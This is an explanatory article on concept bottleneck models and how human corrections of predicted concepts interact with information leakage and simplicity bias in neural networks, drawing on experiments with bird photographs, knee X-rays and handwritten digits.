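# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the intervenability of concept-based models

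## Concept bottlenecks, interventions and what counts as a simple function

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first predicts concepts, which are attributes that people have names for, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". It then uses those concepts to predict the label, which here is the species. A person who notices that a predicted concept is wrong can overwrite it, and the network then recomputes the species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on birds and knee X-rays. One use they had in mind was letting a radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image correct that concept and so update the diagnosis.

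Bottleneck models are one kind of concept-based model, a term for any neural network that predicts human-understandable concepts along with a label. In many newer concept-based models, the second step, which predicts the label, also receives information about the image that no concept expresses. This tends to raise accuracy, but it can also prevent a person from improving the prediction by correcting the concepts. If the network predicts the species from this extra information, correcting "black wings" may not change the answer, or may make it worse.

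Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simpler functions when more complex ones fit equally well. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) proposed that this tendency can keep concept-based models correctable, provided their training includes the right loss. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, October 2026) showed limits of the proposal.

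### One photograph, two losses

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems? (2026)*, a study with human participants, contains a conveniently small model. It separates two sparrows with six concepts. Three of them point to Le Conte's sparrow and three to the Savannah sparrow. Suppose the photograph shows a Le Conte's sparrow and the model makes these predictions (the numbers are invented):

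| Concept | Points to | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow nape | Le Conte's | 0.6 | 1 |
| yellow breast | Le Conte's | 0.2 | 1 |
| solid belly | Le Conte's | 0.3 | 1 |
| brown crown | Savannah | 0.4 | 0 |
| white throat | Savannah | 0.4 | 0 |
| striped breast | Savannah | 0.8 | 0 |

The concept encoder, g, is the part of the network that turns pixels into these six numbers. Each number sits in a concept slot, the part of the representation that a correction to that concept overwrites. The label predictor, f, receives only the six numbers. Suppose f adds the first three, subtracts the last three, and predicts "Le Conte's" if the result is positive. Here it computes 1.1 − 1.6 = −0.5 and predicts "Savannah", which is wrong.

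Training needs a measure of error for each step. The concept loss compares every slot with the true concept value, usually using cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For "striped breast", the model assigned a probability of 0.2 to the correct answer ("no"), so the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. For "yellow nape", the loss is about 0.5. The label loss does the same for the species.

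In the general form that Espinosa Zarlenga describes, each slot can hold a vector instead of a single number, and a scoring function turns that vector into a probability for the concept. The representation may also have a residual part, R, which may carry any information from the image and which corrections do not change. Ĉ stands for the predicted concepts and C for the true ones.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g and f:

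- **Independent** training fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns to predict true concepts from images, f learns to predict labels from true concepts, and f first receives predicted concepts at test time.
- **Sequential** training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to the errors that g tends to make.
- **Joint** training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number that the experimenter picks.

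Joint training approaches ordinary training, which ignores concepts, as λ goes to zero, and approaches sequential training as λ goes to infinity. At values in between, the label loss can change the encoder, and a slot can come to represent its concept less accurately if that helps predict the species.

On the bird task, species error was 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 19.9% for the joint model, compared with 17.5% for a standard network without concept training. Average concept error was similar across the three, at 3.4% for the first two and 3.1% for the joint model. Joint training therefore improved species accuracy by about four points with almost no change in concept accuracy. Some of that gain may be legitimate, but concept accuracy doesn't show where it came from.

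### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a value that a person supplies and reruns f. In the sparrow example, a birdwatcher sees that the breast has no stripes and changes that slot from 0.8 to 0. The sum becomes 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, and the answer switches to Le Conte's sparrow. The other concepts keep their values, with the nape at 0.6 and the breast at "probably not yellow", because the image does not pass through g again.

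Verghese and colleagues define an intervention on any set S of concepts. Slot i takes the true value Cᵢ if i is in S and keeps the prediction Ĉᵢ otherwise, while R stays fixed. Experimenters usually simulate the person who intervenes by reading the true values from the dataset. The intervention acts on the model and does not imply anything about causes in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in the knee may not cause arthritis, but giving the model the true swelling value can still improve its diagnosis.

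In some models a slot holds an unbounded raw score, so no number obviously means "true". For these, Koh and colleagues set the slot to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. They suspected that this workaround was part of the reason their sequential and joint bird models responded less well to corrections.

An intervention curve plots label accuracy, averaged over test images, against the share of concepts corrected. The left end shows accuracy with no corrections, and the right end shows accuracy with every concept set to its true value. Intervenability is the degree to which label predictions improve as more concepts are corrected.

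A rising curve means that f uses the true concepts. On the X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts, correcting two of them cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others at the left end of its curve and better at the right end, as expected, since its f learned from true concepts.

A flat curve may be harmless, because the predictions may have been right already or the corrected concepts may not matter for this label. It may also mean that f takes its information from somewhere that corrections do not reach, which is more worrying. A falling curve is a clearer sign of a problem. It means that f uses the numbers in the concept slots to represent something else, so the true values are misleading input. Koh and colleagues deliberately produced a falling curve with a joint X-ray model that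 had a very small λ of 0.01. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

They also found that on the X-rays a linear f responded less well to corrections than a small three-layer network, though the two had similar accuracy beforehand. They could not explain the difference. This early result counts against the idea that a simpler label predictor is automatically more correctable.

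Two intervention curves are comparable only if the concepts were corrected in a comparable order. The experimenters corrected the most useful concepts first for the X-rays but went in random order for the birds, where many of the corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question and the gain therefore came late. A curve is also an average, so it can rise steadily even when some corrections make the predictions for particular images worse.

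### What the concepts leave out

Whether f benefits from using information beyond the concepts depends on how much the concepts reveal about the label. Information theory has a measure for this, which a coin example can explain.

Someone tosses a fair coin in the next room. The uncertainty about the result Y is its entropy, H(Y), which is one bit. A messenger then gives a report C of the result, but such reports are wrong one time in ten. With error rate p = 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), or about 0.47 bits. The report has therefore provided 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between Y and C, written I(Y;C). A clear photograph X of the coin then removes the last 0.47 bits. This amount is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), which measures how much X adds about Y for someone who already has C. If the messenger were always right, it would be zero,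 even though the photograph on its own would still provide one bit.

In a concept-based model, X is the image, C the true concepts and Y the label. A concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) > 0, meaning the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack. For example, two bird species might share every listed concept and differ only in beak length, which is not listed. A strict bottleneck could not distinguish them, however well it predicted the concepts.

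*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model can learn in training to encode signs of spread in its concept slots. A clinician who then corrects the tumour grade also unknowingly changes the model's information about spread.

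Definitions of incompleteness vary a little. Verghese and colleagues call a concept set incomplete when H(Y|C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the label remains once the concepts are known. The choice of definition matters when the label depends on something the image does not show, such as a blood test. H(Y|C) is then positive, even though the image may contain no further information about the label.

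Leakage is information in a concept representation, about the label or about other concepts, that the true concept value does not contain. It has two forms. Label leakage means that

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

so that slot i reveals more about the label than the true concept i does. Inter-concept leakage means that

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ),

so that slot i reveals more about a different concept j than the true concept i does.

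A slot for a yes/no concept can hold extra information because its value can be any decimal between 0 and 1. Parisini and colleagues use a toy task with two yes/no concepts, in which the label is "yes" if at least one concept is true. Suppose each concept is true half the time, independently of the other. The first concept then carries 0.31 bits about the label and none about the second concept. Suppose also that the first slot takes the value 0.9 when its concept is true, 0.4 when its concept is false but the label is "yes", and 0.1 when both are false. With a cut-off at 0.5, the slot gives the first concept correctly every time. But its three levels also determine the label completely, so they carry 0.81 bits about it, and they carry half a bit about the second concept. Both inequalities therefore hold even though concept accuracy is perfect.

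An f trained on such a slot could predict the label just by checking whether the value exceeds 0.25. If a user sees 0.4, confirms that the concept is false, and enters the true value, 0, the predicted label changes from right to wrong.

Trained networks behave similarly, though less cleanly. Parisini and colleagues plotted the predictions in the first concept slot for several models. In a model with independent training and yes/no concept values, the predictions clustered near two values, as they should. In a joint model with λ = 1, they had further structure that depended on the label and the second concept. At λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like that of the label than that of the concept.

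The inequalities can miss leakage because they compare totals. A slot that predicts its own concept badly loses information, and this loss can offset what has leaked in. The terminology can also be confusing, because *Foundations of Interpretable Models (2025)* uses "task leakage" to mean I(Y;X|C) > 0, which is incompleteness, a property of the data before any model is trained. The paper also holds that extra label information can be useful if it is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

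### The CUB birds

The standard dataset for this research is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models (2023)*. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, marked 312 yes/no attributes. The labels were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, they gave all of them that label. They then dropped the concepts present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

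Almost everyone has used that version since. Its 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as the possible wing colours. Experimenters correct a whole group at a time, as *Concept Embedding Models (2022)* did, because a person can name a wing's colour from a single look.

The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept values, and each species has its own profile. As a side effect, the 112 concepts together identify the species, so the set is complete by construction. Researchers therefore have to delete concepts to study incomplete sets, and Espinosa Zarlenga's CUB experiments on incompleteness keep as few as 22.

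It also means that a network could get every concept right without looking at any of them, by recognising the species and looking up its profile. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level values with what annotators recorded for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and dropping the less certain annotations barely raised that figure. Some of the mismatch comes from concepts that are hidden in the photograph, but in nearly two thirds of the conflicts the annotator had seen a concept that the species profile lacked. The models in the audit reached about 95% concept accuracy against the species-level values, whereas a model that reported only what was visible in each photograph would score about 82%.

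They then trained classifiers on the original per-image annotations alone. The best one identified 37.5% of test birds, whereas common concept-based models exceed 70%. The gap is wide, although 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations come from one worker per image and contain errors, and a network can pick up degrees of evidence that a yes/no mark discards. The gap also explains why Saralajew and colleagues, who mean the concepts an annotator could see, call CUB incomplete, while Espinosa Zarlenga, who means the concepts after the vote, calls it complete.

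A "correction" on CUB therefore supplies what the species typically looks like, which is not always what the photograph shows. Part of the improvement in a CUB intervention curve comes from the experimenter supplying pieces of the species profile. Koh and colleagues tried to limit this by setting concepts to zero when the body part was not visible, and they still called their results optimistic. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models (2024)* describes the relation between concepts and classes on CUB as strong and simple, and attributes the good performance of ordinary bottleneck models there to their reliance on the concepts.

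### Four meanings of "simple"

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization? (2026)* lists "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" in the literature. Four meanings of "simple" matter for concept-based models.

The most general definition of a simple function is one with a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, as *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks (2023)* illustrates with example strings. To apply this measure to a function, one treats the list of its outputs as the string. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions (2018)* uses approximations. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression and is low for strings with repeated patterns.

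A function can be simple in a second sense if it has low frequency, meaning its output changes slowly as its input changes. *SimBa (2024)* splits the function into waves and measures its complexity as their average frequency, weighted by strength. This is Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k), where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k.

A function can also be simple because it depends on few input directions. For example, a function of an image with many thousands of pixel values might use only one weighted sum of them. A nearly linear function is simple too. Many networks divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each, so a network with few regions is close to a single linear function.

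These meanings often agree. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor (2023)* reports that different complexity measures correlate well on the problem it studies. It also mentions the output string 0101…, which has the highest possible entropy because it has as many ones as zeros, but has a very short description. Read as a function along a line, this string switches at every step, so it has the highest possible frequency. If the inputs are binary numbers, however, the same string just copies the last digit, which is linear and uses a single input direction. Whether a function counts as simple can therefore depend on how the input is written down. It can also depend on the network. *The Local Learning Coefficient (2023)* separates the complexity of a task from the complexity of a particular model that performs it, and uses the identity function and a random lookup table to construct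 a case where the two diverge.

For the sparrows, an f that takes "striped breast" from its slot and gives it a fixed weight is about as simple as a function can be, in any of these senses. So is an f that takes the species from one activation in the residual R, which means that looking at f alone does not separate the two. Any difference in simplicity has to come from the encoder, which must compute these quantities from pixels, or from a training method that makes one route harder than the other. Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal depends on such a difference, because if a model may store label information anywhere, something has to make it use the slot that a person can correct.

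## 2018 to 2020: the first evidence that networks prefer simple functions

The evidence that training favours simpler functions grew out of a puzzle about generalisation. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary networks could memorise random labels for the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Yet networks trained on the real labels do well on photographs outside the training set. The training images can't explain this on their own, because some functions fit all of them and fail on everything else. Something about networks, or about how people train them, must favour functions that generalise, and a preference for simple functions was one possible explanation.

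Between 2018 and 2020, researchers reported three findings that people now group under "simplicity bias". A network with randomly chosen parameters (its adjustable numbers) tends to compute a simple function. During training, networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. A trained network may also rely on the simplest useful feature of its input and ignore the others.

### What random parameters compute

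In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis first studied the parameter-function map, before considering training. This map takes a setting θ of all the parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings compute the same function. For example, a large negative number in the last layer can make the network output "no" for every input, whatever its other parameters are. The map is biased if many more settings compute some functions than others.

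The main experiment used a network small enough to count functions one by one. It had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Across ten billion random parameter settings, some functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which is about 1.1% for the most common one. If this pattern held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but the samples could only reach the upper part of that range.

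The common functions were also simple, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity. The algorithm behind this measure reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, starting a new word whenever it can no longer copy from what came earlier. If N is the number of words and n the length of the string, the complexity is

K(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x read forwards) + N(x read backwards)] / 2,

or just log₂(n) if every digit is the same. Here log₂(128) = 7, so the function that always answers "no" scores 7. The string 0101… splits into a 0, a 1 and one long copy, which makes three words in either direction and a score of 21. A string of coin flips offers little to copy and scores several times higher.

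The theory behind the experiment puts a ceiling on the probability of each function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. The ceiling therefore falls exponentially as complexity rises. If a were 1, a function that scores 21 would have a ceiling about 16,000 times lower than one that scores 7.

One explanation for this ceiling is that a likely function always has a short description, such as "run this network design on random parameters and take the fifth most common result". The description is short only if the network design is simple to state, which is one of the conditions for the bound. The design meets this condition because a short program can read a list of parameters, fill in the network and run it on every input. The bound also requires that there be far more parameter settings than functions and that the map from parameters to functions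 be nonlinear. The bound determines only what form a bias would take, so the evidence that a bias exists comes from the sampling.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues could not count functions this way for realistic networks. For a four-layer image network they instead estimated the probability of various ways of labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and again the more probable labellings were simpler. They also turned the bias into a guarantee about new images. Let P(U) be the probability that random parameters give the correct label to all m training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

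−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

A labelling that random parameters produce fairly often therefore has a lower guaranteed maximum error. For an image network trained on 10,000 images in two classes, this maximum was 13.4% on handwritten digits and 48.5% on CIFAR-10. The real errors were 2.3% and 32.0%. The guarantees are loose, and the one for CIFAR-10 is barely better than guessing, but they rank the two tasks correctly.

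The guarantee assumes that training picks almost evenly among all the parameter settings that fit the training data. On the small yes/no network, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that two training methods reached particular functions about as often as this assumption predicts. They left out plain stochastic gradient descent because it failed to fit the training data. In networks trained on real images, the weights varied about ten times less than the calculation assumed, and using the measured value raised the guaranteed error above 50%. The researchers suggested that training may add its own bias to the one in the map.

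### What training learns first

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, starts from random parameters and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of examples. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared networks at each stage of this process with a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the pixels.

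Similar accuracy would not be enough to show that a network has learned something linear, since two classifiers can be right equally often on different images. They therefore measured how much of the network's success the linear classifier accounts for. With F for the network's answer, L for the linear classifier's answer and Y for the label, this is

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If the last term, a conditional mutual information, is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

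They ran the comparison on four two-class tasks: low versus high handwritten digits, animals versus objects in CIFAR-10, the first five CIFAR-10 classes versus the last five, and an artificial task built from a sine wave. When each network first matched the linear classifier, that classifier explained 74% to 80% of the network's performance. A hypothetical classifier that was equally accurate but right on random examples explained between 2% and 52%. The gap was smallest on the digits, at 79% versus 52%. The networks improved with further training, but the amount of their performance that the linear classifier explained stayed about the same. The networks kept what they had learned early, even when trained until they fitted every training example.

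The linear phase can account for only a small part of what a network learns. On the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, the best linear classifier is about 58% accurate, while an 18-layer network reaches over 90%. To follow the rest of the large network's training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared it with smaller networks of two, four and six layers that they had trained to imitate it. Each smaller network explained the large network's performance up to a point in training, and the deeper ones did so for longer. They acknowledged that the phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks, and that the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity.

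"Near-linear" describes only how the network behaves on data like the training data. In one small example, the boundary between the two classes was far from linear elsewhere. The result also depends on where training starts. When training started from parameters that already fitted some randomly labelled points, the network learned to fit the training set but did not improve on new data.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, had already found that a network learned low frequencies before high ones. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. During training they measured how much of each wave the network had learned. The order was the same even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest, so that the stronger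 waves accounted for most of the initial error.

They offered a partial explanation. The size of a network's weights limits how steeply its output can change, and gradient descent increases the weights gradually. In the experiment, the weights did grow as the network learned the higher frequencies.

Frequencies are hard to measure directly for images because images have hundreds of pixel values or more. Rahaman and colleagues therefore added a wave to the correct answers for two classes of handwritten digits and checked how well the network still learned the original task. A low-frequency wave hurt performance, but a high-frequency wave hardly affected the best result because the network learned the true answers before it learned the wave. Its performance on the original task then got worse as it fitted the wave. However, they also noted that high frequencies become easier to learn if the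 data lie on a surface with a complicated shape inside the input space.

This tendency is called "spectral bias" or the "Frequency Principle" (*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, 2022). In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) gave a theoretical account using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes a network's output on others. They proved that training splits into separate directions, each converging at its own speed. When the data is spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns smoother patterns faster. Most of the early evidence came from theory or simplified experiments, but Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) later found spectral bias in modern image classifiers too, in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. In their tests, changes to training that raised accuracy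 on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones near the examples of each class, so low frequency was not always better.

### Which feature a trained network uses

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network that learns a simple function first goes on to use the rest of the input. It used data in which several features were each enough to determine the label.

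Each coordinate in the artificial datasets is a separate feature. In a linear coordinate, one class has values from −1 to −0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 1, so a single cut separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in k stripes, and separating them takes k − 1 cuts. A feature's simplicity is measured by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. One dataset, LMS-5, has a linear coordinate and 49 coordinates with five slabs. Another, MS-(5,7), has one coordinate with five slabs and 49 with seven. Any single coordinate is enough to predict the label perfectly. A random rotation of the data keeps the features from lining up with particular network inputs.

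For a version with images, they stacked a handwritten MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. The dataset, called MNIST-CIFAR, had 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They intended the digit to be the simple feature, but did not count linear pieces for images.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised one part of the input at a time. To randomise the digit, for instance, they replaced it in each test example with the digit from another example drawn at random, and left the photograph and the label unchanged. The digits still look normal, but they no longer help predict the label. They then measured the AUC, which is how well the network's outputs separate the two classes (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

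| Dataset | Simplest feature | AUC with the simplest feature randomised | AUC with all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear coordinate | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab coordinate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks did no better than chance when the simplest feature was randomised, although the other features still gave the right answer. Randomising all the other features instead did not reduce the networks' accuracy and barely changed the distribution of their raw output scores, so the complex features were not adding even a little confidence.

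The networks could have learned the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate from the artificial data, networks of the same kind learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. GoogLeNet, an established image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks alone but ignored them completely once the digit was added, as did MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a wide network used only the simple one. The result also held for other pairs of digits and objects and, on the artificial data, for several training methods and two common techniques against overfitting.

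They also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and pure noise in the rest. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are at least roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. The slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

Shah and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on the simple feature only because it gave perfect accuracy. They made the linear coordinate noisy, so that it could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of 49 seven-slab coordinates could still predict it perfectly. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. Test accuracy was 94% to 95%, and randomising the linear coordinate again reduced it to chance. Training accuracy was higher, from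 98.4% to 99.9%. The networks had evidently memorised most of the training examples that the noisy coordinate misclassified, instead of learning a slab coordinate that would have classified every example correctly.

Averaging several networks did not solve the problem, because they all relied on the same noisy coordinate. Adversarial training, which also trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, left the complex features unused too. But networks that started with weights from a solution using the slabs kept part of their reliance on the slabs.

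The experiments are convincing about these datasets, but the datasets are extreme because their features differ sharply in simplicity. The experimenters also knew in advance which features were simpler. In a photograph of a bird, colour, shape and background overlap, and nobody has counted the linear pieces for each. Shah and colleagues presented the wider relevance of their results as a conjecture, and work from 2022 onwards found exceptions.

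### Why none of these findings implies the others

The bias in random parameters comes from how many settings produce each function, and it involves no training. Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope of the loss, so it could in principle end up in a small region of unusual settings. Only experiments can show whether it usually does, so Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had to test their assumption about training separately.

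A model can also learn in a particular order without any bias in its random parameters. Suppose a model's parameters are the strengths of ten sine waves. If all ten strengths are drawn from the same distribution, random settings favour no frequency. But if the model were trained with larger steps for the slow waves, it would learn those first. By the end of training it would have learned all ten, so it would have no lasting preference for the slow ones.

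A neural network that learns a simple function first may later move beyond it or keep relying on it. Nakkiran and colleagues' 18-layer network first learned something close to a linear function, then moved well beyond it. Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on the linear coordinate, even when it was noisy and better features were available. The difference matters for Espinosa Zarlenga's June 2026 argument about where a trained model keeps label information, which can't be established from the order of learning.

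A network's final preference for the simple feature also does not reveal the order in which it learned the features. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the networks at first relied only on the slab coordinates, which are the complex feature. Those that started no more than halfway from random weights to a full slab solution ended up relying only on the linear coordinate, which is the simple feature.

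Whether the networks chose the simpler function on the noisy dataset depends on how simplicity is measured. They used the linear coordinate, which is simpler than a seven-slab coordinate when measured by the number of linear pieces each feature needs. But the linear coordinate alone would get about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples wrong, so a linear rule that fit them all would need a long list of memorised exceptions. A rule that uses one seven-slab coordinate fits every example and takes only a few lines to write down, so training should have found it if training always favoured the function with the shortest description.

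## 2020 to 2022: concept predictions are found to carry extra label information

Koh and colleagues expected that if a model's predicted concepts mostly matched the true ones, replacing the few wrong predictions would improve the label prediction. Their experiments supported this on knee X-rays but only partly on birds.

The X-ray dataset has 36,369 images, each with an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and ten clinical concepts, such as how much the space in the joint has narrowed. The root mean square error was 0.435 of a grade with independent training, 0.418 with sequential or joint training, and 0.441 for a standard network. The three training methods had nearly equal concept errors. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy. All three models improved when the experimenters corrected concepts, but the extra joint model with λ = 0.01 did not.

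On the CUB birds, the joint model was the most accurate of the three, but the only one whose accuracy did not improve with corrections. The researchers trained another joint model whose label predictor received probabilities between 0 and 1, so that they would not have to choose raw scores to stand for "present" and "absent". Corrections worked better on this model, but species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The researchers suspected that squashing the scores into this range had made training harder. Another possibility is that the raw scores had carried information about the species that was harder to extract after squashing.

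### One concept instead of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They gave the X-ray models a single concept slot and repeated the experiment for each of the ten concepts. They compared the resulting grade predictions with predictions made from the true value of the same concept. If a slot contains only its concept, it should not predict the grade much better than the true value does.

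| Input to the label predictor | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model's predictions | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model's predictions | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint model's predictions | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one slot as with ten. With one concept, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, while predicting it from the joint model's slot gave an error of 0.44. The slot must have contained a good deal of information about the grade that the concept lacks.

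Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential model to be similar to the true values, and explained that its encoder has no incentive to learn about the label. But the sequential model matched or beat the true values on all ten concepts, by up to 0.09. These gaps are small compared with the joint model's, but they are all in the same direction. Later in 2021, other researchers found leakage in sequential models too.

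Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to see which parts of a bird photograph determine a concept score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs with every method they tried. The encoder could predict these concepts correctly, but apparently not from the wing or the leg.

Independent models had the same problem, so the label loss cannot be the only cause. The majority vote on CUB may explain the problem, since it lets an encoder get the leg colour right by recognising the species. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) later reported similar maps, including one for a photograph of Le Conte's sparrow, where the model didn't need to see the bill to predict that it was short. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck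 Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautioned that researchers also need to test datasets with separate concept labels for each image before concluding that these models can't use the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves doubted that existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks.

The maps are also weaker evidence of leakage than the one-concept test. They show which part of the image a score comes from, not whether the score carries extra information about the label. An encoder could infer leg colour from the head and still output only the true value.

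### How 0.7 and 0.9 can encode a species

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The true value of the concept "black wings" is 1 for every photograph, so it carries no information about the species. Now suppose the encoder gives the concept a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept prediction is always correct. But a label predictor can also identify the species every time by checking whether the score exceeds 0.8, so the score carries one bit of information about the label.

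Joint training favours this arrangement. If the encoder gave every photograph 0.9, the concept loss would be −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the label predictor could only guess, giving a label loss of ln 2, or 0.693. With scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the average concept loss rises to 0.231, but the label loss can fall almost to zero. Encoding the species therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 0.693/0.126, or about 5.5.

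A larger λ shrinks the difference between the scores but doesn't necessarily remove it. Scores of 0.91 and 0.89 raise the average concept loss by only about 0.00006, so they lower the total loss for any λ up to about 11,000, provided the label predictor can learn to separate such close values.

As in the earlier toy task, entering the correct values then lowers accuracy. If a birdwatcher enters 1 for every photograph, the label predictor always chooses the first species, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

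### Leakage without training on the label

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained without the label loss. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. Since odd and even digits were equally common, the true concepts allowed only 50% accuracy. They trained the encoder on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its scores. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

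The scores were informative because they reflect how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the scores preserve some of those differences. The "4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Similarly, the second bird species above might get 0.7 just because its wings are a duller black. The label predictor can use that difference even though the encoder never received the species labels.

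*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reported the same pattern on other artificial data with uninformative concepts. Label accuracy was high with continuous scores and fell to about 50% with 0/1 values.

Concept predictions can carry extra label information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues created up to 100 such concepts, each by dividing the space of pixel values with a random flat boundary and calling the images on one side "true". The label was again whether the digit was odd or even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

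| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from 0/1 values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

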